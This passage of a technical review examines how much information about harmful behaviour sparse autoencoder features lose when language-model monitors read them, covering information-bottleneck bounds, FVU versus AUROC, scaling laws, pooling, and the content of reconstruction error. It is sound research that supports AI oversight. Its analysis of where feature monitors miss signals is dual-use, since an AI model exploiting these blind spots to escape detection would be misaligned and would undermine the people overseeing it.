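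The inequality gives the direction of the change but not its size. For the size, we can split the activation's information in two:

I(x; y) = I(z; y) + I(x; y | z)

The last term is the number of bits the activation adds about the label once z is known, which is exactly what the monitor loses. An SAE's features determine the rebuilt activation x̂, so for a monitor that reads every feature, the loss equals I(e; y | z), the information about the label that the reconstruction error e adds to the features. A large error does no harm if it adds no such information.

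When the loss is zero, z is *sufficient* for the label, which *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) writes as I(x; y | z) = 0. A sufficient description can be as small as one bit if, for example, the label is whether a text is in French and the bit is always right, even though the activation can't be rebuilt from that bit. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves that, for any bit limit, compressing a sufficient description further can preserve as much information about the label as compressing x directly.

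Real features are at best nearly sufficient. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) bounds the resulting error. If z leaves out ε nats of information about the label (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the probability of harm that an ideal reader computes from z differs from the one computed from x by at most √(ε/2) on average. For a loss of 0.01 bits, or 0.0069 nats, the average difference is at most 0.06.

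How much a loss of 0.01 bits matters depends on the label's own uncertainty. If half of all cases are harmful, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the loss is small. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, the label has just 0.011 bits, and the monitor may have lost nearly all its information about the label.

### A warning in half a percent of the variance

Suppose y is +1 for harmful cases and −1 for harmless ones, and both are equally common. One coordinate of the activation, s, equals the label plus Gaussian noise with variance 1:

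s = y + noise

The label and the noise each contribute 1 to the variance of s, for a total of 2. The other coordinates, which are unrelated to the label, have a combined variance of 398, so s accounts for 0.5 percent of the total variance of 400.

If a monitor uses s as its score, the score of a random harmful case minus that of a random harmless one has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. The harmful case therefore scores higher with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, which is the AUROC. Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below u. Because of the noise, s provides only about 0.49 bits of information about the label.

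| What the monitor reads | FVU | AUROC | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Everything except s | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only s | 0.995 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Only the sign of s | 0.997 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

Dropping s raises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only half a percentage point, but it reduces the monitor to chance performance. The monitor performs as well as before when s is the only part kept, even though the reconstruction is then very poor.

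AUROC and variance diverge because AUROC depends on the size of the label's shift relative to the noise in the same direction, whereas variance depends on the absolute sizes of both. If we multiply s by 10, its variance rises from 2 to 200 and its AUROC stays at 0.92. Training an SAE on squared error would then strongly favor preserving s. At its original size, reverse water-filling allocates no bits to s at any water level above 2.

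### How much variance do real labels occupy?

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained dense probes to tell true statements from false ones in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured how much of the activations' variance lay along each probe's direction. At layer 25, the share was 17 percent for statements about which country a city is in and 29 percent for two such statements joined. For one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", it was only 1 percent, although true and false sums were still visibly separate.

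The closest match to the worked example is a counting task, with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. The probe had an AUROC of 0.82, though its direction held only 1.1 percent of the variance. The strongest direction perpendicular to the probe's held 43 percent.

This doesn't prove that an SAE would lose the signal. The direction holds 1.1 percent of the variance, well above the average of about 0.02 percent per direction for activations with 4,096 entries, and other directions may carry the same information. But an SAE could discard the whole direction and still explain almost 99 percent of the variance.

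Other work gives mixed evidence. In one layer studied in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a single direction held 92 percent of the variance, but it tracked the activation's overall length almost perfectly and had little to do with the labels. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), the signal that predicted errors in a model's confidence seemed to be spread over many weak directions, even in early layers where three directions held over 90 percent of the variance.

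In a counterexample from *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), keeping only the 64 directions with the most variance barely changed the AUROC of a simple probe for rhetorical questions. The probe measures how far an activation lies along the line between the two class averages, and when those averages are far apart, the gap itself adds variance. Some labels therefore survive compression that favours variance, but the variance figures alone don't show which ones.

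FVU becomes particularly misleading when one direction dwarfs the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few enormous activation values put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the FVU splits into

FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU of everything else)

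SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first part is nearly zero, and the second has a tiny weight. For the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The error outside that direction was about 890 times the reported error. Qwen is an extreme case. In Gemma Scope 2, a published set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, it was only about 2.1 times the reported error.

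Better reconstruction can go with worse detection. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained 40 SAEs in the usual way and 40 more on *whitened* activations, which they rotated and rescaled so that every direction had the same variance. They then tested how well the single best feature predicted the answer to each of 35 yes-or-no questions.

| SAE design | Variance explained, usual → whitened | One-feature accuracy, usual → whitened |
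|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.3% → 77.2% | 75.7% → 81.2% |
| TopK | 83.7% → 79.4% | 75.4% → 80.9% |

Whitening made the reconstructions worse but the features more accurate in both designs. Sarawatula and Klindt warn that whitening also gives directions that contain only noise the same importance as the others, which may be one reason the reconstructions got worse. They used two small models. A monitor that reads many features might gain less from whitening than one that reads a single feature.

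### Compressing with the label in view

If reconstruction is the wrong target, a compressor can aim at the label instead. Tishby and colleagues (2000), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced the standard way to do this. The *information bottleneck* chooses a code t, computed from the activation x, that minimises

−I(t; y) + λ I(x; t)

I(t; y) is how much information the code t carries about the label y, and I(x; t) is how much it retains about the activation x. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls these relevance and complexity. The number λ sets how much relevance an extra bit of complexity must add to be worth keeping. At λ = 0.1, it must add more than 0.1 bits. The ideal would be a minimal sufficient code, which keeps everything relevant to the label and nothing else. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes that most distributions have no exact code of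 this kind, so relevance has to be traded off against complexity.

In the worked example with λ = 0.1 and a budget of one bit, sending the sign of s scores −0.37 + 0.1 = −0.27, and sending nothing scores 0. Sending the sign of the activation's strongest coordinate scores +0.1, the worst of the three, because the bit adds 0.1 to the score but carries no information about harm. Yet a code designed for squared error would usually use its one bit for that coordinate.

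A dense probe also compresses the activation, and much more severely than a list of 16 features does, since it turns thousands of entries into a single number. That number can be enough to predict the label because the probe's weights are fitted to the labels. In the example, the best logistic regression gives s a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 0, and its output σ(2s) is exactly the probability of harm given the whole activation. The small number of features hurts a feature monitor less than the fact that SAE training fixed their directions before anyone specified the label.

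A sparse probe uses labels only to choose among the SAE's directions, but this choice strongly affects accuracy. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector for answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model was given. They ranked SAE features by their mutual information with the label and cut the list from 1,024 features to one. Accuracy fell much more gradually than when they removed features at random.

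However, choosing features well can't make up for a dictionary that splits the warning across many features. Suppose the label shifts 16 coordinates by ±0.25 each, with independent noise of variance 1, and the SAE has one feature for each coordinate. A dense probe can add all 16 coordinates, and the sum separates the cases as well as s did.

| Features read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
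| 16 | 0.92 |

If a single feature pointed along the sum, the monitor would need only that feature. The number of features therefore matters when the dictionary's directions fit the label badly, and we need experiments to find out how often that happens.

A feature can keep all the relevant information and still be hard to interpret. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine networks in which each component is trained to predict one named concept. That training doesn't stop a component from encoding other things too, in the worst case the entire input. They propose penalizing I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that component zⱼ holds about the input beyond its concept cⱼ. Such extra content can help a monitor even though it makes the feature harder to interpret, as with the shell-commands feature that also detected concealment.

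### What a limited reader can use

Probes trained on dense activations sometimes perform worse than probes trained on features, even though processing can't add information. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which compares ideal decoders that can perform any computation, because a logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encryption. An intercepted message contains the same information about the enemy's plans before and after decryption, but only the decrypted version is any use to a reader without unlimited computing power. They therefore define information relative to a class of readers V:

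I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x)

H_V(y | x) is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve when predicting y from x, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the reader assigned to the correct label. H_V(y) is the same quantity for readers without access to x. The *usable information* is H_V(y) − H_V(y | x). If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. If V is a narrower class, such as logistic regressions, processing x can increase the usable information.

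An SAE's encoder can increase usable information without increasing mutual information because ReLU is not linear. Suppose one coordinate a is 0 in harmless cases and either +2 or −2, equally often, in harmful ones. A logistic regression on a can't separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones, because any weight that raises the score at +2 lowers it at −2. If the SAE has a feature for each direction, ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), their sum is 2 in every harmful case and 0 in every harmless one. Usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information stays at 1 bit. A monitor that reads only one of the two features misses half the harmful cases.

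The encoder also destroys information when it sets most features to zero. Xiong and colleagues measured this loss in Llama-3.2-1B by training their detector on feature values from before and after that step.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| AggreFact | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| TofuEval | 68.7% | 56.4% |

On TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries, the sparsity step removed about two thirds of the detector's advantage over guessing. But the values from before that step are a poor substitute for features, because nearly all of them are non-zero on every token and a person would again have to read a long list of numbers.

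Detection also depends on how flexible the classifier is. Xiong and colleagues kept the same selected features from Llama-2-7B but replaced logistic regression with a model that fits a separate curve to each feature and adds the results. AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.82 on summaries and from 0.85 to 0.88 on question answering. Some of the information that seems lost is therefore still in the features, but logistic regression did not extract it.

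Limited training data is another reason why compression can help. Turgeman and Tirer analysed a classifier that estimates the average of each class from N examples and assigns new cases to the nearer average. With Gaussian classes, equal noise in every direction and balanced data, its error rate is approximately

Q(√S ÷ √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)))

where d is the number of entries, S is the squared distance from the midpoint to either class average divided by the noise variance, and Q(u) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds u. The error rises with d because every additional entry adds noise to the estimated averages.

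With S = 1 and 100 examples per class, the classifier errs 41 percent of the time when the activation has 4,096 entries. If we compress the activation to 128 entries without bringing the class averages closer together, the error falls to 22 percent. The best possible classifier errs 16 percent of the time in both cases. Turgeman and Tirer prove that such a compression lowers this approximate error for every finite N, although the benefit disappears as N grows.

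The condition about the class averages is crucial. The paper shows that a suitable compression can be found from unlabelled data, but its model makes this easy because the noise is equal everywhere, so the direction that separates the classes also has the most variance. The coordinate s separates the classes without having the most variance, so a compression that kept only the highest-variance directions would discard it and raise the error to 50 percent. Regularisation, which discourages large weights, also protects real dense probes from some of the noise that hurts this simple classifier.

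Xiong and colleagues also found mixed results. Cutting a logistic regression's input from about 131,000 features to 1,000 raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.77 on summaries and from 0.83 to 0.85 on question answering, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.80 on text generated from structured data.

### Measuring what the features leave out

Subtracting a feature monitor's score from a dense probe's is a poor way to measure the loss, because each may detect cases that the other misses. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a better method. They train one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation they want to study:

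gain = performance(baseline + representation) − performance(baseline)

To apply this to a monitor, we would use the features as the baseline and the full activation as the representation. If we measure performance as negative average surprise, the gain over the baseline estimates how much usable information about the label the activation holds beyond the features. This information is the limited reader's version of I(x; y | z).

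For example, suppose a sparse probe and a dense probe each extract 0.30 bits about a label, and a probe that reads both inputs extracts 0.45. The conditional measure shows that the features leave out 0.15 bits, even though the simple difference between the sparse and dense probes is zero.

Hewitt and colleagues used the method to study grammar in ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. With ordinary probing, they found 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings in the lower layer and 0.16 in the upper one. With conditional probing, they found 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the upper layer losing information that the embeddings already contained. A safety team could misjudge its features in the same way. However, the combined probe needs many labelled examples, because with too few it may overfit the full activation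 and make the features look more complete than they are.

### How much can one rare feature reveal?

A monitor usually has to judge a whole answer or transcript, while features fire on individual tokens. Xiong and colleagues keep each feature's maximum over all T tokens, a step known as *max pooling*, and prove a theorem about how much this maximum reveals. They assume that:

- the feature fires on each token independently, with probability p₁ in harmful texts and p₀ in harmless ones;
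- its strength when it fires has the same distribution in both;
- it is rare enough that it seldom fires even once in a text.

Their own label marks unsupported answers, but the mathematics is the same for any yes-or-no label. If π is the share of harmful texts and p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₀, the information is approximately

I ≈ π(1 − π) ÷ (2 ln 2) × T(p₁ − p₀)² ÷ p̄

It grows in proportion to the length of the text and to the square of the difference in firing rates.

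Suppose that a text has T = 100 tokens, that a feature's firing rate is 0.002 in harmful texts and 0.001 in harmless ones, and that there are equal numbers of each. The first factor is 0.25 ÷ 1.386 ≈ 0.18 and the second is 100 × 0.001² ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 0.067, which gives about 0.012 bits. The theorem's error term is of order (Tp̄)² ≈ 0.02, which is larger than this result, so the result needs checking. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) measures how much a feature's on-off state reveals about which of two datasets a text came from. In this example, the feature fires at least once in 18.1 percent of harmful texts and 9.5 percent of harmless ones, and the same calculation gives 0.011 bits.

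So a feature that fires twice as often in harmful texts provides only about one percent of the information needed to tell whether a text is harmful, and its AUROC is 0.54. Adding more features helps slowly. If 16 such features fire independently within each class, together they provide at most 0.18 bits and reach an AUROC of about 0.76. Matching the 0.49 bits from the single coordinate s would take at least 43 of them, and more if they tend to fire on the same texts.

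A rare feature is far more valuable if it never fires in harmless texts. With firing rates of 0.002 in harmful texts and 0 in harmless ones, its AUROC is only 0.59, because it doesn't fire in 82 percent of harmful texts. But it flags the other 18 percent with no false alarms, which may be more useful to a safety team than a higher AUROC with many false alarms. A short list of rare features can therefore work well as tripwires even when it would be a poor general detector.

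Longer texts need a different summary. Over 10,000 tokens, the feature with rates of 0.002 and 0.001 fires about 20 times in a harmful transcript and 10 times in a harmless one, so whether it fired at all barely distinguishes the two. Taking its maximum strength gives an AUROC of only 0.67, because each of the 30 firings is equally likely to be the strongest and the harmful transcript has two thirds of them. Counting the same feature's firings gives about 0.97, so the loss comes entirely from the pooling.

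Anthropic's training monitor kept the highest activation of each feature in each transcript. This makes sense if misconduct makes a feature fire unusually strongly, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. But a maximum over a long transcript will miss much of the feature's evidence if misconduct makes it fire more often at ordinary strength.

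## How large is the reconstruction error in practice, and does it shrink with bigger dictionaries?

In the SAEs researchers have measured, reconstruction error falls slowly as the dictionary grows, and much less at some layers than at others.

### The scaling law for GPT-4

The law that later work builds on comes from Gao and colleagues, who in 2024 trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to their errors:

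L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), n is the number of features in the dictionary, and k is the number active on each token. (This k is the SAE's L0, not the number of features a monitor reads.) The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate set by the exponent α(k). B(k) is a floor that the fitted curve approaches but never reaches. For GPT-4, the fit gives

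A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 50 active features, the exponent is about 0.18 and the floor is about 0.19. Doubling the dictionary cuts the first term by only 12 percent, and halving that term takes a dictionary about 46 times as large. The table shows the formula's predictions.

| Features in the dictionary | FVU with 50 active | FVU with 128 active |
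|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.19 | 0.18 |

A dictionary a thousand times larger removes less than half of the error. Using more active features also reduces the error, but it barely lowers the minimum error and gives a person more features to read.

Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. The floor describes where the curve seems to flatten over the dictionary sizes they trained. It can't be a true limit for unlimited dictionaries, because an SAE with one feature for every possible activation would have no error. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of entries in the activation.

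Two other results from Gao and colleagues are discouraging for monitors of frontier models. With 32 active features, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The number of training tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving also grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features in the dictionary, so a dictionary ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many features it uses, since many stop firing during training and never recover. Up to 90 percent did so when Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, although they reduced this to 7 percent in their SAE with 16 million features.

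"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports a test in which the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE replaced the activation at one layer of GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute. A feature monitor leaves the model's computation unchanged, so it would not cause this drop in performance. But the result shows that the features left out a good deal of information that GPT-4 uses, and a monitor reading those features would lack it too.

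Some of the error in older SAEs comes from the penalty on the total strength of the features, which makes the SAE underestimate every feature's strength. If a feature's true strength is 2 and the penalty is 0.4 per unit, the training loss is (2 − z)² + 0.4z, where z is the SAE's estimate, and this is lowest at z = 1.8. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that this happens even when the SAE has picked the right features. TopK SAEs avoid the problem because they have no such penalty. The survey adds that avoiding this error doesn't mean the SAE has found the model's true concepts, and recommends reporting reconstruction, sparsity and downstream loss separately.

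### Why some layers are harder than others

The 2024 law describes a single layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) examined every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using 844 SAEs from Google's public Gemma Scope collection. In the 9B model, the error rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle of the network, dipped, and jumped again at the last few layers. Allowing more active features lowered the whole curve without changing its shape.

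They then fitted the scaling law separately at each of the 68 layers. Most layers had SAEs in only two dictionary sizes (16K and 65K features for the smaller model, 16K and 128K for the larger), so they left out the floor and in effect measured the slope between two points. With 50 active features, the exponent was low in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through the model, where it was within roughly 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.18. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma in this respect, Gao and colleagues measured at a depth where larger dictionaries help more than usual, and their law predicts too much improvement for the middle and final layers.

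Sometimes a larger dictionary doesn't help. In the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the 128K-feature dictionary had a higher error than the 16K-feature one at 50 active features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries of 16K and 65K features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and suggested that at one layer the larger dictionary may have learned a more fragmented and less effective representation.

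Zaher and colleagues explain the differences between layers by the shape of the activations. A layer's activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. The surface's *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. A small set of features can only span a flat region, so it fits a small patch of the surface well and a large or strongly curved patch badly. A bigger dictionary can cover the surface with smaller patches, but the number of patches needed grows rapidly with the intrinsic dimension. On a surface with 20 dimensions, halving the width of every patch takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many patches. The intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26 at the layers the researchers studied most closely.

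Their measure of curvature accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the exponent across layers in the 9B model and 98 percent in the 2B model. Neighbouring layers are alike, though, so almost anything that changes smoothly with depth would fit well. To check this, they held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted the exponents there. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 96 percent of the variation in the 9B model and 83 percent in the 2B model. The best formula based on depth alone explained 18 percent in the 9B model, and in the 2B model every such formula did worse than guessing the average. A relationship fitted to one model also predicted the other's exponents well, but the two models belong to the same family, so this is weak evidence that the relationship holds for others.

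The collection had enough dictionary sizes at six layers, three in each model, to estimate the floor where the error levels off. Layers with more curvature and a higher intrinsic dimension had higher floors. For the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 when the fit included a floor, and between 0.12 and 0.23 when it didn't. So these layers differ mainly in their floors, and hardly at all in how fast the rest of the error falls.

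Six layers are not much evidence, and curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces where they could set each independently. They trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 features on each surface. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast the error fell, while curvature alone explained 9 percent. For the error that remained at 4,096 features, curvature alone explained 51 percent of the variation and dimension alone explained 23 percent. On perfectly flat surfaces, the SAEs had almost no error.

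Gao and colleagues had offered the explanation that part of the activation might be unstructured noise. They found an exponent of only 0.04 for SAEs trained on pure noise, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar length. In the newer account, perfectly structured activations can also be hard to reconstruct if they lie on a curved surface.

It is uncertain whether the "wall" is a true limit. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that curvature leaves an error even with unlimited features, because any 50 directions span a flat space. That argument holds only if the flat patches stay the same size, but they shrink as the dictionary grows. In their conclusion, the researchers are more careful and leave the infinite case open. Undertraining may also explain some of the flattening. Google trained its million-feature SAEs on 16 billion tokens, but by the n^0.65 rule these SAEs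 needed about 60 billion to be as well trained as the 16K-feature ones. The experiment on artificial surfaces doesn't have this problem, because the researchers used the same stopping rule at every dictionary size.

The choice of layer may therefore matter as much for a monitor as the size of the dictionary. Anthropic's training monitor read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. If Claude follows Gemma's pattern, that layer comes after the ones with the largest reconstruction error. However, the layer where an SAE reconstructs best may not be the one where misconduct is easiest to detect.

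### Why "loss recovered" looks so good

Many papers report downstream loss as the share "recovered" relative to zeroing the activation. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, gives the formula as

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. A score of 1 means the reconstruction left the loss unchanged.

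The score makes an SAE look more faithful than it is because H₀ is so high. Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats per token normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 12 with zeros. The score is then 9.8 ÷ 10, or 98 percent, even though a rise of 0.2 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on average. If the baseline were a milder form of damage that raised the loss to only 4, the same SAE would score 90 percent.

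The SAE with 16 million features looks much better on one measure than on another. It scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered, but by the measure Gao and colleagues prefer, it lost the benefit of nine tenths of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The score is also of little use for choosing between SAEs. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, compared several designs, and all but one reached full recovery at every sparsity level tested. *SAEBench* treats the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, because small improvements in that trade-off don't reliably make the features better for other tasks.

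### When one direction dominates the variance

FVU can also make an SAE look more accurate than it is. A few enormous activation values can put most of the variance along one direction, as the previous section explained, and SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan measured how much error this hides. Their SAEs read the middle layer of each model, had four features for every entry of the activation, and kept 64 active. They report both total error and error outside the dominant direction for nine models. For five of these, the table gives both errors and the rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

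| Model | Total FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 14% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 26% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28% | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 22% | 0.080 |

Across all nine models, the SAEs missed between 11 and 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Total FVU is a poor guide to how much the loss rises. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU, yet its loss rises the least, less even than that of Qwen, which has by far the lowest total FVU. The second column is a fairer description of what the SAE leaves out, but it doesn't rank the models by rise in loss either.

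Delisle and Tan also varied the size of the dictionary on GPT-2. With 1,536 features, the SAE missed 17.6 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. With 3,072 it missed 14.9 percent, and with 6,144 it missed 13.1 percent, so each doubling removed an eighth to a sixth of the error. Keeping the dictionary at 3,072 features and doubling the active ones from 64 to 128 reduced the error more, to 11.3 percent. But at 8 bits per strength, doubling the active features adds about 830 bits per token to the description, while doubling the dictionary adds 64.

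The dominant direction also uses up features that could describe something else. On the tokens with enormous values, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features to rebuild that one direction. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In Qwen, this cut the error elsewhere by 34 percent and the rise in loss by 44 percent. In the other eight models, it cut the error by 5 percent or less, so most of their error has some other cause.

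A monitor could also suffer from this if its designers choose features by importance, meaning how much the model's predictions worsen when they delete a feature. Several features can combine in many ways to form the same direction, and each training run finds a different combination. In GPT-2, the features that formed the dominant direction ranked among the most important. On average, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. With the dominant direction removed, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 had counterparts in the affected models.

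Whether a published FVU has this problem depends largely on how the developers prepared the activations. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the total error on the original activations, but only 1.03 times after each activation is centred and rescaled to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do before training. This preparation probably explains much of the gap between their FVUs of 20 to 50 percent and the figures below 1 percent seen for other SAEs. The two errors are also nearly equal in Google's original Gemma Scope and in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Meta's Llama. In Qwen Scope, the error outside the dominant direction is typically about 99 times the total, but the ratio falls to about 1.03 without the roughly 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths, which its developers also left out in training.

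### What happens when the error is left out

Researchers trace a model's computation through its features by drawing an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are features and the links show how strongly each one influences the next. They usually add *error nodes* to carry whatever the features fail to describe. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tested what those nodes contribute in Llama-2-7B-chat. They used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to predict the output of part of a layer. With the error nodes, the predictions differed from the original model's by an average KL divergence of 0.0014, where 0 means identical predictions. Without them, the divergence was 46.96, so the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original ones.

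This illustration uses only ten samples. The close match with error nodes is nearly automatic, because those nodes contain exactly what the features lack. The failure without them is more informative but an extreme case, because each transcoder had only 4,096 features and every layer had one, so errors could build up through the network. A monitor that reads an SAE at a single layer doesn't have this build-up.

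### Does a lower error make the features a better guide to behaviour?

A reviewer who wants to explain an alarm may need to know what several features do together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether SAEs with less reconstruction error are better for this. They took the 16 strongest features on a prompt, deleted random subsets, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They used some of the subsets to estimate each feature's effect, then added up these effects to predict the results for other subsets.

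They compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B on three simple behaviours, including copying and subject-verb agreement. One measure of failure was how often the sum predicted a change in the wrong direction. Its correlation with FVU was between −0.11 and −0.01, so prompts with a larger reconstruction error had, if anything, slightly fewer wrong predictions. A second measure was how far the subset the sum ranked highest fell short of the best available subset. Its correlation with FVU was at most 0.03.

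The researchers' own measure, the share of the variation in behaviour that the summed effects fail to explain, did better. It correlated with the two kinds of failure at 0.27 to 0.43 and 0.20 to 0.24, respectively. Some of that is expected, because they computed the measure from the same kind of prediction errors.

These results don't show that the reconstruction error is harmless, because Ma and colleagues left it in place whenever they deleted features. The model could therefore still use everything the SAE had failed to describe, whereas a monitor that reads only features would lose that information. The experiment does show that, at least for these six SAEs, choosing the one with the lowest FVU is not a reliable way to get features that combine more predictably.

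## What is in the part that the features leave out?

If the reconstruction error consists mainly of concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet, a larger dictionary should eventually recover what the monitor is missing. A larger dictionary would help much less if the error comes from mistakes the SAE introduces, or from a part of the activation that a few directions describe badly.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Google's Gemma Scope SAEs at all 26 layers of a model, with 16,000 features per layer and about 100 of them active. The share of the variance that the features missed ranged from 6 percent at the first layer to 53 percent at layer 22. The paper kept this missing part as an unexplained error term.

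### A linear test of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation:

ê = Bx + a

B is a table of weights and a is a list of constants. Regression chooses both to bring ê as close as possible to the true error e, which divides the error into two parts:

e = linear error + nonlinear error

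The linear error is the prediction ê, and the nonlinear error is whatever the prediction misses.

The earlier example, where the fourth entry of the activation carried concealment, shows why this split is informative. If an SAE has no concealment feature, its error on every token contains exactly that entry. A linear map can predict this perfectly by copying the entry, so a missing feature produces linear error. An SAE might instead have a feature for shell commands but overstate its strength on some tokens and understate it on others. If these mistakes follow no linear pattern, no choice of B can predict them, and they count as nonlinear error. A feature that the dictionary contains but the SAE drops on some tokens, as in the original example, contributes to both parts.

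Engels and colleagues ran the test on public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted the map on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance (R²), depending on the layer, the dictionary size and the number of active features.

The linear map predicts more than shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to return activations that are too short. If an SAE always returned 90 percent of the activation, the error would be the other 10 percent, and a linear map could predict it exactly. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine of 1. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but Engels and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5.

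The size of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on the activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length. Except in the first few layers, it did much better than predictions from the token's identity, the activation's length or the number of active features. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly, so a monitor that switches to a larger dictionary will probably still have its largest errors on the same tokens.

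### What a larger dictionary removes

Engels and colleagues tracked how each part changes as dictionaries grow. They added the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the activation's variance was still unexplained, which is the nonlinear part of the FVU. At the middle layers they studied most closely, this part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. The table illustrates this pattern with invented numbers.

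| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Total FVU | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Linear part | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Nonlinear part | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| R² of the linear map | 50% | 38% |

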